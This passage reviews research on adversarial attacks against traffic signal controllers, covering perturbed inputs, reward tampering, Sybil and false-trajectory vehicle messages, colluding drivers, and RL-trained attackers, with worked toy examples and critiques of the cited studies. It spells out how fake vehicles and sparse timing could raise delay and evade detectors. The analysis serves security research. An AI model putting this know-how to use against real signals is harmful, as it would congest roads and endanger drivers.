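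In every case, waiting time was longer under attack than with fixed-time control. However, the team did not attack a programmed controller such as max pressure, which might barely react to a change of 0.007 in each input.

### What vehicles can change

The gradient-sign attack alters every input at once, and Haydari assumes that the attacker can reach the controller's input directly. Even the black-box attacker needs access to the data pipeline, since "black-box" refers only to what the attacker knows about the network. An attacker with this access could replace the counts with any numbers, so the only reason to keep the changes small is to avoid detection.

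Vehicle messages cannot reproduce those changes. On the 40-vehicle scale, steps of 0.01 and 0.007 equal 0.4 and 0.28 vehicles, but a false message adds either one whole vehicle to a count or none. False messages also cannot hide the real cars in a queue, except for the attacker's own car, which can disappear from its lane by reporting a false position.

In the four-queue example, an attacker who can only add false vehicles would leave the north and south queues unchanged and add two vehicles on the east. This still flips the decision, since east–west now wins by 16 to 15. A larger north–south lead would require more false vehicles.

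The saliency attack is closer to something that vehicles could do, and Haydari suggests that it could be carried out with compromised cars or Sybil vehicles, non-existent vehicles that one sender simulates using several identities. But on the road, changing one input can change another. If a lane holds 4 vehicles averaging 5 metres per second, adding one stationary false vehicle makes it 5 vehicles averaging 4. To change only the count, an attacker would have to match the false vehicle's speed to the average. Altering 40% of 32 inputs also means changing 13 numbers across at least seven lanes. The experiment changed the numbers directly, so it doesn't show how much delay false vehicles would have caused.

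Xu and colleagues' *Robustness Analysis of Discrete State-Based Reinforcement Learning Models in Traffic Signal Control* (2023) is further from the street. Saleh and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack that changes the controller's state in ways a sender could not inject. The attacker also needs write access to the controller's input. The method comes from Carlini and Wagner, who also worked on image recognition. Instead of taking a step of fixed size, the attacker searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong decision:

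$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert + c\, g(x + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the state, and $g$ is a penalty that stays positive until the controller switches to another phase. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the switch gets relative to the size of the change. With the four queues above, the smallest change in Euclidean distance moves each count by just over 0.25 vehicles, compared with 0.4 for the gradient-sign step. The search makes the change harder to notice but no easier to produce with false vehicles.

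### Editing the reward

Ren, Zhang and colleagues published two black-box attacks in 2024. *Promoting or Hindering* perturbs the reward instead of the state, so the attacker must be able to alter the reward.

An attacker who changes only the reward can make a PPO controller gradually unlearn a good decision, even though all its traffic data are correct. Suppose the critic's value estimate is 10 both before and after a decision, the discount factor is 0.99 and the true reward is 0.7. The advantage is 0.7 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.6, so training makes the chosen phase more likely. If the attacker changes the reward to −0.7, the advantage becomes −0.8 and training makes that phase less likely.

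No vehicle broadcasts a reward, and a frozen policy, like the one in the Cologne example, doesn't use rewards. The attacker would therefore have to get into the training process or find a signal that continues to learn after installation. If such a signal computed its reward from vehicle reports, reports of false vehicles could distort it indirectly. But those reports would also change the state, and the attacker could not set the reward to any value they liked.

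### Choosing when to attack

The second attack, described by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, targets a group of signals that learn together across several intersections. The attacker can make only a limited number of attacks and reserves them for critical states, which are identified by a threshold that adjusts over time. In SUMO, the attack significantly reduced the signals' performance. Saleh and colleagues note that the attacker needs traffic data from beyond a single approach, and that a sender could not inject the altered states.

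A signal that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. An attacker who alters the input to every decision leaves 360 false inputs that could be detected, while one who alters 5% leaves 18, separated by long runs of unaltered inputs. Altering so few helps the attacker most against detectors that add up evidence over successive decisions, such as the one Haydari and colleagues built, because occasional false inputs may never provide enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

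Attacking less often only makes sense if the chosen decisions do most of the damage. At the toy intersection from the first section, up to five vehicles leave every 10 seconds and the longer queue goes first. Counting 10 seconds for each vehicle still queued after each interval gives a rough measure of waiting:

- With 9 vehicles on the north and 8 on the east, the total is 220 vehicle-seconds. If an attacker flips the first decision, the total is still 220.
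- With 1 on the north and 9 on the east, the total is 60. A flipped first decision raises it to 130, because the green serves one car while nine wait.

The first decision is easy to flip, but flipping it achieves nothing. An attacker would gain from flipping the second, but that takes 9 false vehicles on the north. Under this rule, a tiny change can only flip decisions that hardly matter. A neural policy's scores need not rise smoothly with queue length, so it may have states where a small change leads to a very bad choice. A timed attack depends on finding such states, which can be scarce, as Saleh and colleagues found when they re-created a critical-step rule in 2026.

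Timing also matters for false vehicle messages. A non-existent car that appears only when it would change an important decision gives a detector less evidence than one that stays in the queue for an hour. However, the attacker has to recognize the right moment before the controller acts, which requires more information about the traffic than constantly reporting a long queue does.

### False trajectories across a network

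*A Semi-Black-Box Approach for Falsified Trajectory Injection Attack Against Network Signal Control* (Liu, Yu, Su and Ma, presented at a conference on intelligent transport in 2025) returned to changes that vehicles could produce. The attacker uses a surrogate model to design false vehicle trajectories and injects them across a network of signals. Huang and colleagues used decision trees as a surrogate for I-SIG, and these have no useful gradients. Liu and colleagues use a saliency rule to calculate which inputs matter most, and their attacker directs false vehicles at those.

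A false trajectory changes the controller's state through the same calculations as a real car's trajectory. Saleh and colleagues therefore list the attack as realizable and as not using the target's parameters.

The attacker must still know the traffic on more than one approach and inject reports at several places. A false vehicle is also harder to keep believable in a network, because a car that appears to pass through one intersection should soon reach the next. The attacker has to continue the trajectory there or risk someone noticing that the car has vanished. Continuing it would also add to a queue at the second signal, whether or not that helps the attack.

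## 2021 to 2024: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can use gradients to find which inputs to change, but not which false vehicles would produce those changes or how the traffic will develop over the next ten minutes. From 2021, several groups trained a second program to learn this by trial and error. The program sends false reports in a traffic simulator, is rewarded for the delay they cause or the time they save certain drivers, and gradually learns which reports earn the most reward. The method works against any controller. The early targets were programmed controllers, except for the learned signal that Qu, Tang and Ma attacked.

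### The signal as part of the attacker's environment

Researchers formulate the learned attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, as they do when training signals, but the attacker's environment includes the signal as well as the traffic.

The attacker's state is whatever it can observe, such as the number of vehicles on each approach and the current green. Its action is a set of false reports, which may be empty. The target controller then reads the true and false reports together and selects a phase, the simulator moves the vehicles, and the attacker receives its reward. If the aim is disruption, a simple reward is

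$$r_t = \sum_{i} w_{i,t} - c\,n_t$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the time that real vehicle $i$ spends waiting during step $t$, $n_t$ is the number of fake vehicles the attacker adds, and $c$ is a cost per fake vehicle. A selfish group of drivers $C$ wants its own members to wait less, whatever happens to everyone else:

$$r_t = -\sum_{i \in C} w_{i,t}$$

Published rewards differ in detail, but each has one of these two aims.

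The attacker maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over time, which matters because a false report may do little damage until later. At the toy intersection with four vehicles on the north and nine on the east, reporting six fake vehicles on the north gives it the first green. If the attacker then stops, total waiting rises only from 120 to 130 vehicle-seconds. But if it reports nine fake vehicles on the now-empty north, the queues tie, the green stays on the north, and the nine real vehicles on the east wait another 10 seconds. The attacker can repeat this. The first false report is valuable mainly because it lets the attacker hold up nine vehicles on the east instead of four on the north.

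A deep Q-network can learn this from experience. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step training moves the estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose the network's estimate for a certain injection is 100. The attacker tries it, receives a reward of 90, and reaches a state where the network's highest estimate for any action is 80. With a discount factor of 0.85, the new target is 90 + 0.85 × 80 = 158, so the estimate for the injection rises.

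Nothing in this update uses the target controller's parameters. The same is true of methods that adjust the attacker's policy directly. If $\pi_\phi$ is that policy, $\phi$ its parameters and $R$ the total reward of a simulated run, then

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the attacker's actions and the probabilities of the environment's state transitions. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms, which include the target controller, don't contain $\phi$, so they vanish from the gradient. The formula is therefore the same whether the controller is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

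The attacker needs a great many trials against either the target controller or a close copy. Researchers run the real controller inside the simulator, which gives the attacker unlimited trials. An attack that doesn't use the controller's parameters can therefore still depend on access that few outsiders would have.

### Learning where and how fast to add fake vehicles

In *Reinforcement Learning-driven Attack on Road Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), Seifollahpour Arabi, Halabi and Zulkernine trained an agent to inject Sybil vehicles at an intersection under actuated control. Dominguez Trujillo's master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2021), covers attacks of this type on adaptive control.

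Arabi and colleagues' agent greatly increased total waiting time, but as Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, the simulator treated fake vehicles as solid objects, and other cars braked and queued behind them. A fake vehicle consists only of radio messages, so real drivers would pass straight through its reported position. Some of the measured waiting therefore came from queues that would not form on a real street.

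Irfan and colleagues built their own attack on a programmed controller that responds to waiting time. The simulated intersection has four approaches with three lanes each. Every 5 seconds, the controller calculates the average wait per vehicle for each through and left-turn movement, and gives a green light to the compatible pair with the highest average. A vehicle's wait resets to zero when it moves off. Without an attack, the average wait was below 10 seconds for every movement.

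The agent, a small deep Q-network, observes the number of vehicles on each approach, the current phase and the time left in it. At each simulation step it picks one of 11 actions. It can do nothing, add one fake vehicle to any of the four through or four left-turn movements, or add one to each of two opposite through movements. Three of the researchers had earlier searched for a good injection rate by trial and error, which was too laborious to do for several approaches at once.

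To stop the fake vehicles from blocking real ones, the team deleted each fake as soon as it braked harder than a threshold. Simulated drivers constantly adjust their speed slightly, even on an open road, so a threshold of zero would have deleted nearly every fake immediately. The team set the threshold at 1.02 metres per second squared because 95% of the braking by unobstructed fake vehicles was gentler than that.

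This correction probably changes how the attack works. A fake vehicle that disappears before it stops adds no waiting time, but it still counts in the average while it is moving. Suppose four northbound cars have each waited 20 seconds and three eastbound cars have each waited 15. The averages are 20 and 15, so northbound should go first. Two moving fakes on the northbound side bring its average down to 80 ÷ 6, or 13.3 seconds, and eastbound goes first instead. Fake vehicles can therefore keep their own approach from getting a green light, whereas against I-SIG or the toy intersection they attract one. Irfan and colleagues don't trace this effect, but it follows from their formula. A controller that added up waits instead of averaging them would not have this weakness.

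The agent trained for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Total waiting time climbed for about 11 episodes and then levelled off well above its normal value. The team published the results as graphs, without an overall percentage to compare with the I-SIG results.

For comparison, they trained a baseline agent with an earlier reward:

$$r_t = N_{\text{halt}} - N_{\text{move}} - d\,n_t$$

Here $N_{\text{halt}}$ and $N_{\text{move}}$ are the numbers of stopped and moving vehicles, $n_t$ is the number injected, and $d$ is a constant. A car stopped for two minutes adds no more to this reward than one that has just stopped. The paper credits this agent to Yen and colleagues, but their attack involved no learning, and the description fits Arabi and colleagues' work. The baseline could not inject left-turning vehicles, and its fake vehicles stayed on the road as obstacles. It caused longer waits than the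 new agent on the through movements, but peak waits on the left turns were equal. Because of the obstacles, the comparison doesn't show which agent was better at misleading the signal.

It is also doubtful that the agent learned an optimal injection rate, which was the study's aim. After the first episodes it added about 1,000 fake vehicles per 1,000 steps, close to the figure of about 1,090 for an agent choosing among the 11 actions at random. Its choice of movements did change, since the trained agent added northbound through vehicles most often and never used three of the 11 actions.

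The reward helps explain this. Its penalty is 0.2 times the action's number in the list, not the number of vehicles injected. Action 5, a pair of westbound and eastbound vehicles, has a penalty of 1.0, while action 10, a single northbound left-turner, has a penalty of 2.0. The reward's other term, total waiting time, reaches 200 when ten cars have waited 20 seconds each, so the penalty gave the agent almost no incentive to limit its injections.

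Irfan and colleagues wanted a gradual attack that would not alert the controller, but they set the discount factor to 0.85 per step, so a reward 30 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. At SUMO's default of one second per step, congestion half a minute away has practically no value to the agent. The study shows that an automated attacker can find a harmful pattern of injections without human guidance, but not that learning was necessary, because the team did not test a constant or random stream of fakes that disappeared in the same way.

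### Thirty drivers who want a shorter wait

In Qu, Tang and Ma's study, the attackers are drivers who coordinate what they report to the signals so they can get through town faster. The researchers simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, where several reinforcement-learning signals worked as a multi-agent controller. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles when a signal requested traffic data.

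The colluders are real cars making trips, so each can exaggerate traffic only at its current location. Together they can report at most 270 nonexistent vehicles, spread across the network and over time.

The attack framework, CollusionVeh, has three parts. An encoder shared by all the colluding vehicles compresses the traffic situation into a short list of numbers. Each vehicle also has its own network, called the vehicle interpreter, which uses that list to decide what the vehicle should report. A communication mechanism lets the colluders exchange information before they report. Sharing the encoder makes sense because all the colluders need to interpret the same roads, and one vehicle's experience can improve the encoding that the others use. Each vehicle needs its own interpreter because one car may need a green light on the main road while another in the same traffic needs one on the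 side road.

The 2021 version of the study gives these average waits:

| | Colluding drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 15.33 s | 25.31 s |
| Learned collusion | 1.15 s | 40.93 s |

The colluders' waits fell almost to zero, while everyone else's rose by 62%. Each colluder saved about 14 seconds and each of the other 463 drivers lost nearly 16, so the others lost about 17 seconds for every second the group saved. Although the group had no interest in causing congestion, it raised the average wait across all 493 vehicles by more than half, from 24.7 to 38.5 seconds.

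A simple rule produced most of the colluders' gain. When Qu and colleagues had every colluder always claim to be ten vehicles, the colluders' average wait fell to 1.95 seconds. This was 94% of the saving achieved by the trained networks, which cut the wait by a further 0.8 seconds. With only 30 colluders in the road network, two of them would seldom compete for the same intersection, so claiming the maximum was nearly always a good choice. Learning helps more when an exaggerated claim might hurt another colluder. In 2026, researchers directly examined how often learning beats such rules in other settings.

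These are waiting times, but the stated aim was to reduce total travel time, which also includes driving. Qu, Tang and Ma's 2023 journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*, again reports a significant fall in the colluders' total travel time. It also repeats the finding that the benefit decreases as more vehicles collude, which limits the threat.

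### Why a larger group gains less

To see why, suppose 3 vehicles are waiting on the north side of the toy intersection and 6 on the east. With honest reports, the east goes first and the north's vehicles leave in the second interval. If one colluding driver on the north claims to be ten vehicles, the reported queues are 12 and 6, so the north goes first and the colluder saves 10 seconds.

If a driver near the front of the east queue joins the group and makes the same claim, the reported queues are 12 and 15, so the east goes first, as it would have without any lying. The average saving per colluder falls from 10 seconds to zero. Better coordination wouldn't help them, because giving the north the first green would save one colluder 10 seconds and delay the other by 10.

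If all nine drivers claim to be ten vehicles, the reported queues are 30 and 60, and the signal again makes the choice it would make with honest reports, so exaggerating gives drivers an advantage only over those who don't exaggerate. A learned signal may instead make choices that are poor for everybody, since queues ten times their usual length could be far outside the range it was trained on. Colluders also have to drive on the roads they help to congest, so a large group can lose time in queues it helped create.

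Communication can still help a group whose members have unequal stakes at an intersection. If three colluders are waiting on the north approach and one on the east, the driver on the east can report honestly and let the other three go. This improves the group's average outcome but makes that driver wait longer, and a driver who often has to give way may have little reason to stay in the group.

A disruptive attacker doesn't face this rivalry, because its reward counts everyone's delay. An extra false vehicle is useful wherever it makes the signal plan worse, and no participant needs to reach a destination quickly. Success is harder to measure in practice, because colluding drivers can time their own journeys, while a disruptive attacker has to observe or estimate the waits of all the other vehicles to know the total delay, which a simulator calculates automatically.

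The distinction also affects who might carry out an attack. Irfan and colleagues suggest that someone could have a financial or political interest in congesting a particular road. In Qu and colleagues' scenario, any driver in a hurry has a motive, and benefits on every trip.

### Several vehicles against I-SIG

*Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model Based on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) returns to the goal of disrupting traffic and to I-SIG, the programmed controller from the 2018 study. The researchers, led from Beijing Jiaotong University, wanted to cause more congestion than one vehicle that persistently sends false data, while attacking less often. They assumed that 75% of vehicles were connected and that traffic was at 70% of capacity.

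The attacker controls up to eight genuine connected vehicles at an intersection, one for each movement. At each step it chooses which of them send false reports and what position, speed and acceleration each of those reports gives. With 31 possible positions, 13 speeds and 21 accelerations, one vehicle has 8,463 possible reports. Eight vehicles together have more than 10³¹ combinations, so an exhaustive search like the one Chen and colleagues ran for a single vehicle would be infeasible.

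The researchers narrowed the choice with what they already knew about I-SIG. They defined three types of false report:

- A stopped vehicle far back on the approach, where traffic is really flowing freely, makes the estimated queue longer.
- A moving vehicle in the middle of a real queue makes the estimated queue shorter.
- A vehicle in the zone where cars slow down before joining the queue reduces the estimated number of vehicles for that movement.

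Reports of the same type must go to movements in the same stage of the signal plan, and reports of different types must go to movements in different stages. This lets the attacker exaggerate demand on one road while understating it on the other.

The attacker can understate demand because I-SIG has to estimate where the unconnected quarter of the cars are. If a connected vehicle reports that it is moving where I-SIG would otherwise place a standing queue, I-SIG can estimate a shorter queue and leave the unconnected cars in it out of the count.

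The attacker works out I-SIG's arrival table from the vehicles' messages and uses it as its observation. Like I-SIG, it can't see the unconnected vehicles. The reward at a single intersection is the congestion degree:

$$CD = \max_{k} \frac{q_k}{q_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $q_k$ is the queue for movement $k$ and $q_{\text{normal}}$ is an ordinary queue. If an ordinary queue is 6 vehicles and the longest has grown to 30, the reward is 5, regardless of the other seven movements.

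Wu and colleagues first trained an attacker for a single intersection with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its choices, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre attack. They then used the trained policies to initialize a team with one agent at each intersection. The team shares a reward that rises with the average congestion degree and falls with its spread, so four equally jammed intersections score higher than one severe jam with the same average. During training, a critic receives every agent's observations and actions, and learns how much weight to give each of the others when it evaluates one agent. During the attack, each agent uses only observations from its own intersection.

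At one intersection, over a simulated hour, the results were:

| Attack | Total delay | Rise in delay | Attacks per minute | Attacking vehicles relative to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 678.7 s | | | |
| One vehicle | 1,082.2 s | 59% | 10 | 0.087 |
| Several vehicles | 1,201.3 s | 77% | 6 | 0.063 |

The 59% rise from one vehicle is close to the 61.7% that Chen and colleagues measured on I-SIG's default settings with the same share of connected vehicles. The several-vehicle attack left total delay 11% higher than the one-vehicle attack did. The method cut attack frequency by 40%, from 10 to 6 per minute, and the ratio of attacking vehicles to traffic by 28%. The paper's abstract gives the increase in delay as 15% and mistakenly describes the 40% as the cut in the attack ratio.

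Wu and colleagues also compared the attacks at six intersections. Average delay was 250.3 under the one-vehicle attack and 309.3 under the collaborative one, while the standard deviation between intersections fell from 42.8 to 23.5. Delay was also spread more evenly within each intersection. A single attacking vehicle that always requests one movement congests the conflicting ones, whereas a group can shift its requests and congest every movement in turn. This appears to be the intended effect of the shared reward, which explicitly favours an even spread.

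The extra delay could come from the larger number of vehicles rather than from learning or teamwork. One attack used a single vehicle and the other used up to eight, and the experiments did not include eight vehicles that followed a simple rule, such as always reporting a late arrival. The trained attacker did learn to send no false reports much of the time in light traffic, where false vehicles caused little congestion, and to send several at once in medium traffic.

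Wu and colleagues treat this irregular pattern as evidence of stealth, but they did not test it against a detector. A burst of simultaneous false reports might be easier to notice than reports spread steadily over time. The ratio of attackers to traffic is also a weak measure of concealment, because a successful attack lowers it by holding more real cars at the intersection. Wu and colleagues observed this effect in the one-vehicle attack.

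The attacking vehicles are real cars with valid credentials, so the attacker has to recruit or compromise them and have them within radio range at the right time. Attacking four intersections with all eight vehicles at each would require 32 vehicles.

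## 2025: one fake automated vehicle that reports many others

By 2025, researchers had trained attackers by reinforcement learning and had attacked learned signals, but those signals did not use what vehicles detect around them. *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a learned signal that does use these detections. The attacker invents one connected and automated vehicle (CAV) and a group of vehicles that this CAV reports detecting. The false detections raised average vehicle delay at the signal by 62.5%.

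The three researchers work at Purdue University, and Feng also worked on the 2018 attack on I-SIG. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions* (2025) lists the 12 August 2025 talk as work in progress, so this is an early result.

### Why one identity can now cover many vehicles

In the usual Sybil attack, each fake vehicle needs its own identity. Irfan and colleagues describe an attacker who generates false safety messages for each one, imitating a connected car that obeys the traffic rules. If each fake vehicle sends ten messages a second, 11 of them require 11 identities and 110 messages a second. The issuer of the digital certificates can therefore limit the attack by capping how many valid identities one person can hold.

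Some earlier studies allowed one sender to count as more than one vehicle. I-SIG could infer a whole queue from a single stopped car, and Qu and colleagues let each colluding driver pose as up to ten vehicles. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the total reported for one approach. The attacker could be a compromised device that sends the total under one credential, or a transmitter that poses as many separate cars. They say that the number of credentials needed depends on how the signal collects its reports, and they do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as 20.

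With cooperative perception, it doesn't have to. A single authenticated CAV can claim to have detected 19 ordinary cars, which send no messages and so have no certificates to check. If an attacker holds $m$ identities and the signal accepts up to $d$ detections from each sender, the largest possible number of fake vehicles is

$$F_{\text{self}} = m \qquad\text{or}\qquad F_{\text{shared}} = m(1+d)$$

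The first formula applies when vehicles report only themselves, and the second applies when they also share detections. With $d$ = 19, an attacker needs one identity to fake 20 vehicles and two to fake 40, the most that Saleh and colleagues allow on the attacker's approach.

The reports also look more ordinary. A receiver might notice that 11 supposedly separate cars are all transmitting from the same spot, but it would expect many detections from one transmitter, because an honest CAV sends them too. Merging duplicate detections doesn't remove the fakes, because a fake vehicle on an empty stretch of road duplicates nothing. The signal could ignore any vehicle that only one sender has detected, but it would then miss many of the real cars that shared perception is meant to find.

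Road space still limits how many fake vehicles the fake CAV can report. At 6.56 metres per queued vehicle, the allowance that I-SIG uses, 100 metres of empty lane has room for about 15. They must also be where the fake CAV's supposed sensors could plausibly detect them.

### The toy intersection with shared detections

The toy intersection shows how much the extra vehicles can matter. Four real cars are again waiting on the north approach and nine on the east. Every 10 seconds, up to five vehicles leave from the longer reported queue. Delay and waiting time are the same here because a car is either standing still or gone.

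With honest reports, total delay is 120 vehicle-seconds. Suppose an attacker adds fake vehicles once, at the start, behind the real cars on one approach. The fakes appear to leave at the normal rate when their approach has a green light, so that the queue stays believable.

| Fake vehicles | Identities needed, self-reports only | Identities needed, shared detections | Total delay, fakes on the north | Total delay, fakes on the east |
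|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 170 | 160 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 260 | 200 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 350 | 240 |

In an example with six fakes on the north, one is a fake CAV and the other five are vehicles it claims to detect. The reported queues are 10 on the north and 9 on the east, so the north goes first. Its four real cars leave, along with one fake, while nine cars wait on the east, adding 90 vehicle-seconds. The queues are then 5 and 9, so the east gets the green and four cars remain there, adding 40. The five remaining fakes now outnumber those four cars, so the north gets a green that no real car uses, which adds another 40. The total is 170 vehicle-seconds, a rise of 42%.

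The east approach would have gone first even without the fakes. Fakes there instead keep its green on after the last real car has left, while the four cars on the north wait. Every five extra fakes on the east add 40 vehicle-seconds of delay, compared with 90 on the north, where they hold up nine cars.

In this setup, an attacker with one identity can't cause any extra delay if vehicles report only themselves. If vehicles also share their detections of others, one identity is enough to produce every result in the table. Limiting each person to one identity would therefore stop the attack only in the first case.

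An obvious defense is to limit the number of detections the signal accepts from each sender, but the limit also applies to honest CAVs. Suppose each queue contains one honest CAV that can detect all the other cars in it, and the signal accepts at most four detections per sender. The signal then counts only five of the nine cars in the east queue, but still counts all four in the north queue. A fake CAV in the north queue that reports one false detection raises the count there to six, so the north queue gets the first green. The attacker needs only two fake vehicles, including the fake CAV, instead of the six needed without the limit.

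Cooperative perception can also make the attack harder, because a more complete count makes each fake vehicle less influential. Suppose only one of the four cars on the north and two of the nine on the east have radios. If vehicles report only themselves, the signal counts queues of 1 and 2, and two fake vehicles on the north are enough to reverse its first decision. If shared detections reveal all 13 cars, the attacker needs six fake vehicles, although these require only one identity instead of two. When few cars have radios, the saving in identities is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

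### A signal that can keep or switch

The learned signal that Li and colleagues attacked divides the roads into segments. Its state includes the number of vehicles in each segment and their average speed difference, presumably the gap between their actual speed and the speed they could drive on an empty road. The state also includes the current phase and how long it has lasted.

The signal can either continue the current phase or switch to the next one in a fixed order, whereas the Cologne signal can go straight to any of its eight phases. The fixed order limits what false reports can do, since fake vehicles can't make the signal skip phases. But it also means that false reports can disrupt the phases in between. In a four-phase cycle, a signal in phase 1 has to go through phases 2 and 3 before reaching phase 4. If fake vehicles seem to be waiting for phase 4, the policy may cut phases 2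 and 3 short, even though real drivers need them.

Its reward is a weighted sum of the scaled average delay per vehicle and a penalty for switching. In symbols,

$$r_t = -w_d\,\tilde d_t - w_s\,z_t$$

where $\tilde d_t$ is the scaled average delay, $z_t$ is 1 if the signal switches and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_s$ set the balance between them. The penalty discourages the signal from changing too often.

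This resistance to switching probably makes it easier for an attacker to prolong a green and harder to cut one short. Suppose the toy controller changes the green only when the other queue is longer by at least three vehicles. If the east has the green but no real cars, while four cars wait on the north, the attacker can keep the green on the east with two fake cars. Under the original rule, the attacker would have needed four, enough for a tie. But if four real cars are still on the east and the north is empty, the attacker now needs seven fake cars instead of five to move the green to the north.

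### What the attacker observes and chooses

The attack counts as black-box, although the attacker sees the signal controller's entire input: the vehicle counts and speed differences for every segment, the current phase and its duration.

At each decision, the attacker chooses an approach and a scale. The policy selects the approach using a list of probabilities. The scale is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each segment, that give the fraction of the maximum number of fake vehicles to add there. If an approach has three segments with room for five fake vehicles each, a scale of 0, 0.4 and 1 would add zero, two and five vehicles.

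The choice of segment matters because a standing queue near the stop line calls for a green now, while vehicles farther back may justify extending a green that has already started. I-SIG was most vulnerable to a single car due to arrive late. A neural policy has no written rule in which such a weakness could be seen, so an attacker without its parameters has to find the most influential segments by trial and error.

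The two actions don't set the fake vehicles' speeds, so a separate rule must. That rule could change the attack's effect considerably. Suppose four queued cars on a segment are travelling an average of 12 metres per second below free-flow speed. If the attacker adds four fake cars moving at free-flow speed, the count doubles to eight, but the average shortfall drops to 6 metres per second. The segment then looks busier but less congested, and the policy might respond to either change.

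The attacker's reward resembles the disruptive one in the previous section, with total delay in place of waiting time:

$$R_t = w_1 D_t - w_2 n_t$$

Here $D_t$ is total vehicle delay, $n_t$ is the number of fake vehicles added, and the weights determine how much delay each fake vehicle must cause to be worth adding.

The toy intersection shows how strongly the result can depend on those weights. On the north approach, 6, 11 and 16 fakes add 50, 140 and 230 vehicle-seconds of delay. With a penalty of 5 vehicle-seconds per fake, the net gains are 20, 85 and 150, so the largest attack is best. With a penalty of 20, they are −70, −80 and −90, so the best choice is to add none. An intermediate number is never best in this example because each additional group of five fakes adds the same delay. At a real intersection, further fakes would eventually add less delay, for instance once a green had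 reached its maximum length, so choosing the number carefully would be more useful.

The cost term can't represent the price of identities, since an extra false detection doesn't require another identity. It makes more sense as a rough allowance for the risk that someone notices the attack. But the number of fake vehicles is only one thing that could reveal it. For example, six badly placed vehicles could look more suspicious than 12 in a believable queue.

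### Training both choices together

Li and colleagues trained the attacker with multi-action PPO (multi-PPO), which extends the algorithm from the first section to decisions with several parts.

Ordinary PPO could handle the problem by treating every combination as a separate action. With four approaches, three segments on each and between zero and five fakes per segment, there would be 4 × 6³ = 864 actions. But PPO would then treat seven fakes and eight fakes on the north approach as unrelated actions, even though they are nearly the same attack. A multi-action policy can instead produce four probabilities for the approach and three numbers for the scale.

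If $k$ is the approach and $u$ the list of scales, the probability of the whole decision is

$$\pi(k,u \mid s) = \pi_{\text{app}}(k \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{scale}}(u \mid s,k)$$

The first factor is the probability of choosing that approach in state $s$. The second describes how likely the policy is to choose those scales in that state, given that approach. Because the scales vary continuously, it is a probability density, such as a bell-shaped curve centred on the scales the policy is currently most likely to choose. In a simpler version, the policy chooses the scales without using the selected approach as an input.

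Taking the logarithm separates the two parts:

$$\log \pi(k,u \mid s) = \log \pi_{\text{app}}(k \mid s) + \log \pi_{\text{scale}}(u \mid s,k)$$

Training can therefore adjust each part with its own gradient while using the same advantage for both. If an attack causes more delay than the critic predicted, the policy becomes more likely to choose that approach, and the centre of its scale distribution moves towards the values just sampled. An attack that causes less delay than predicted has the opposite effect on both parts.

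With a shared advantage, a single trial can penalise the wrong choice. At the toy intersection, an agent that chooses the north but adds only one fake gains nothing, and the update may make the north less likely even though it is the better approach. Repeated trials correct this. Suppose the agent starts by choosing each approach half the time and, on either one, is equally likely to add 1 fake or 16. Ignoring the penalty for fakes, the north yields an average of 115 extra vehicle-seconds and the east 60, so training favours the north.

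Large injections become more rewarding as the agent learns where to put the fakes. At the start, adding 16 fakes earns an average reward of 175, since the agent splits its attempts between the two approaches. Once it nearly always chooses the north, the same number earns close to 230. This is the main reason to train the two choices together, since an agent that learned the scale first, with the approach chosen at random, would underestimate the reward from a large injection.

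PPO also has to limit how far both parts change in one update. The ratio between the new and old probabilities of the whole decision is the product of two ratios:

$$\rho_t = \rho_t^{\text{app}}\,\rho_t^{\text{scale}}$$

Suppose an update makes both the chosen approach and the chosen scales 15% more likely. Each ratio is 1.15, within the usual limit of 1.2, but their product is 1.32. Clipping the product would remove the incentive for a combined change that large, while clipping each ratio separately would not. Clipping the product keeps the combined policy closer to the old one, but a large change in one part can leave no incentive to improve the other during that update.

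Like the earlier learned attackers, this one needs the signal itself or a good copy to train against.

### What a 62.5% rise means

A 62.5% rise increases an average delay of 20 seconds to 32.5. It would cancel the benefit of any learned signal that had cut delay by less than about 38%, because 1 ÷ 1.625 is about 0.615. Kwesiga and colleagues' learned signal cut delay by less than that relative to actuated control, so if an attack had the same proportional effect on it, delays would be longer than under actuated control. This is only a rough indication because the two studies used different controllers.

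A moderate increase in average delay can also include a severe increase on a single road. In the toy case with six fakes on the north, total delay rises by 42%. Delay on the east rises from 40 to 170 vehicle-seconds, while the cars on the north save 80.

The figure is close to the 66.7% that Chen and colleagues measured in 2018 with one false vehicle per planning decision. The controllers and traffic differed, so similar figures don't mean the attacks are equally powerful, but they do show that more fake vehicles don't necessarily cause more delay. One late arrival could change I-SIG's whole plan. A controller that uses vehicle counts per segment would usually respond less to one extra vehicle, so inventing a group of vehicles is more useful against it.

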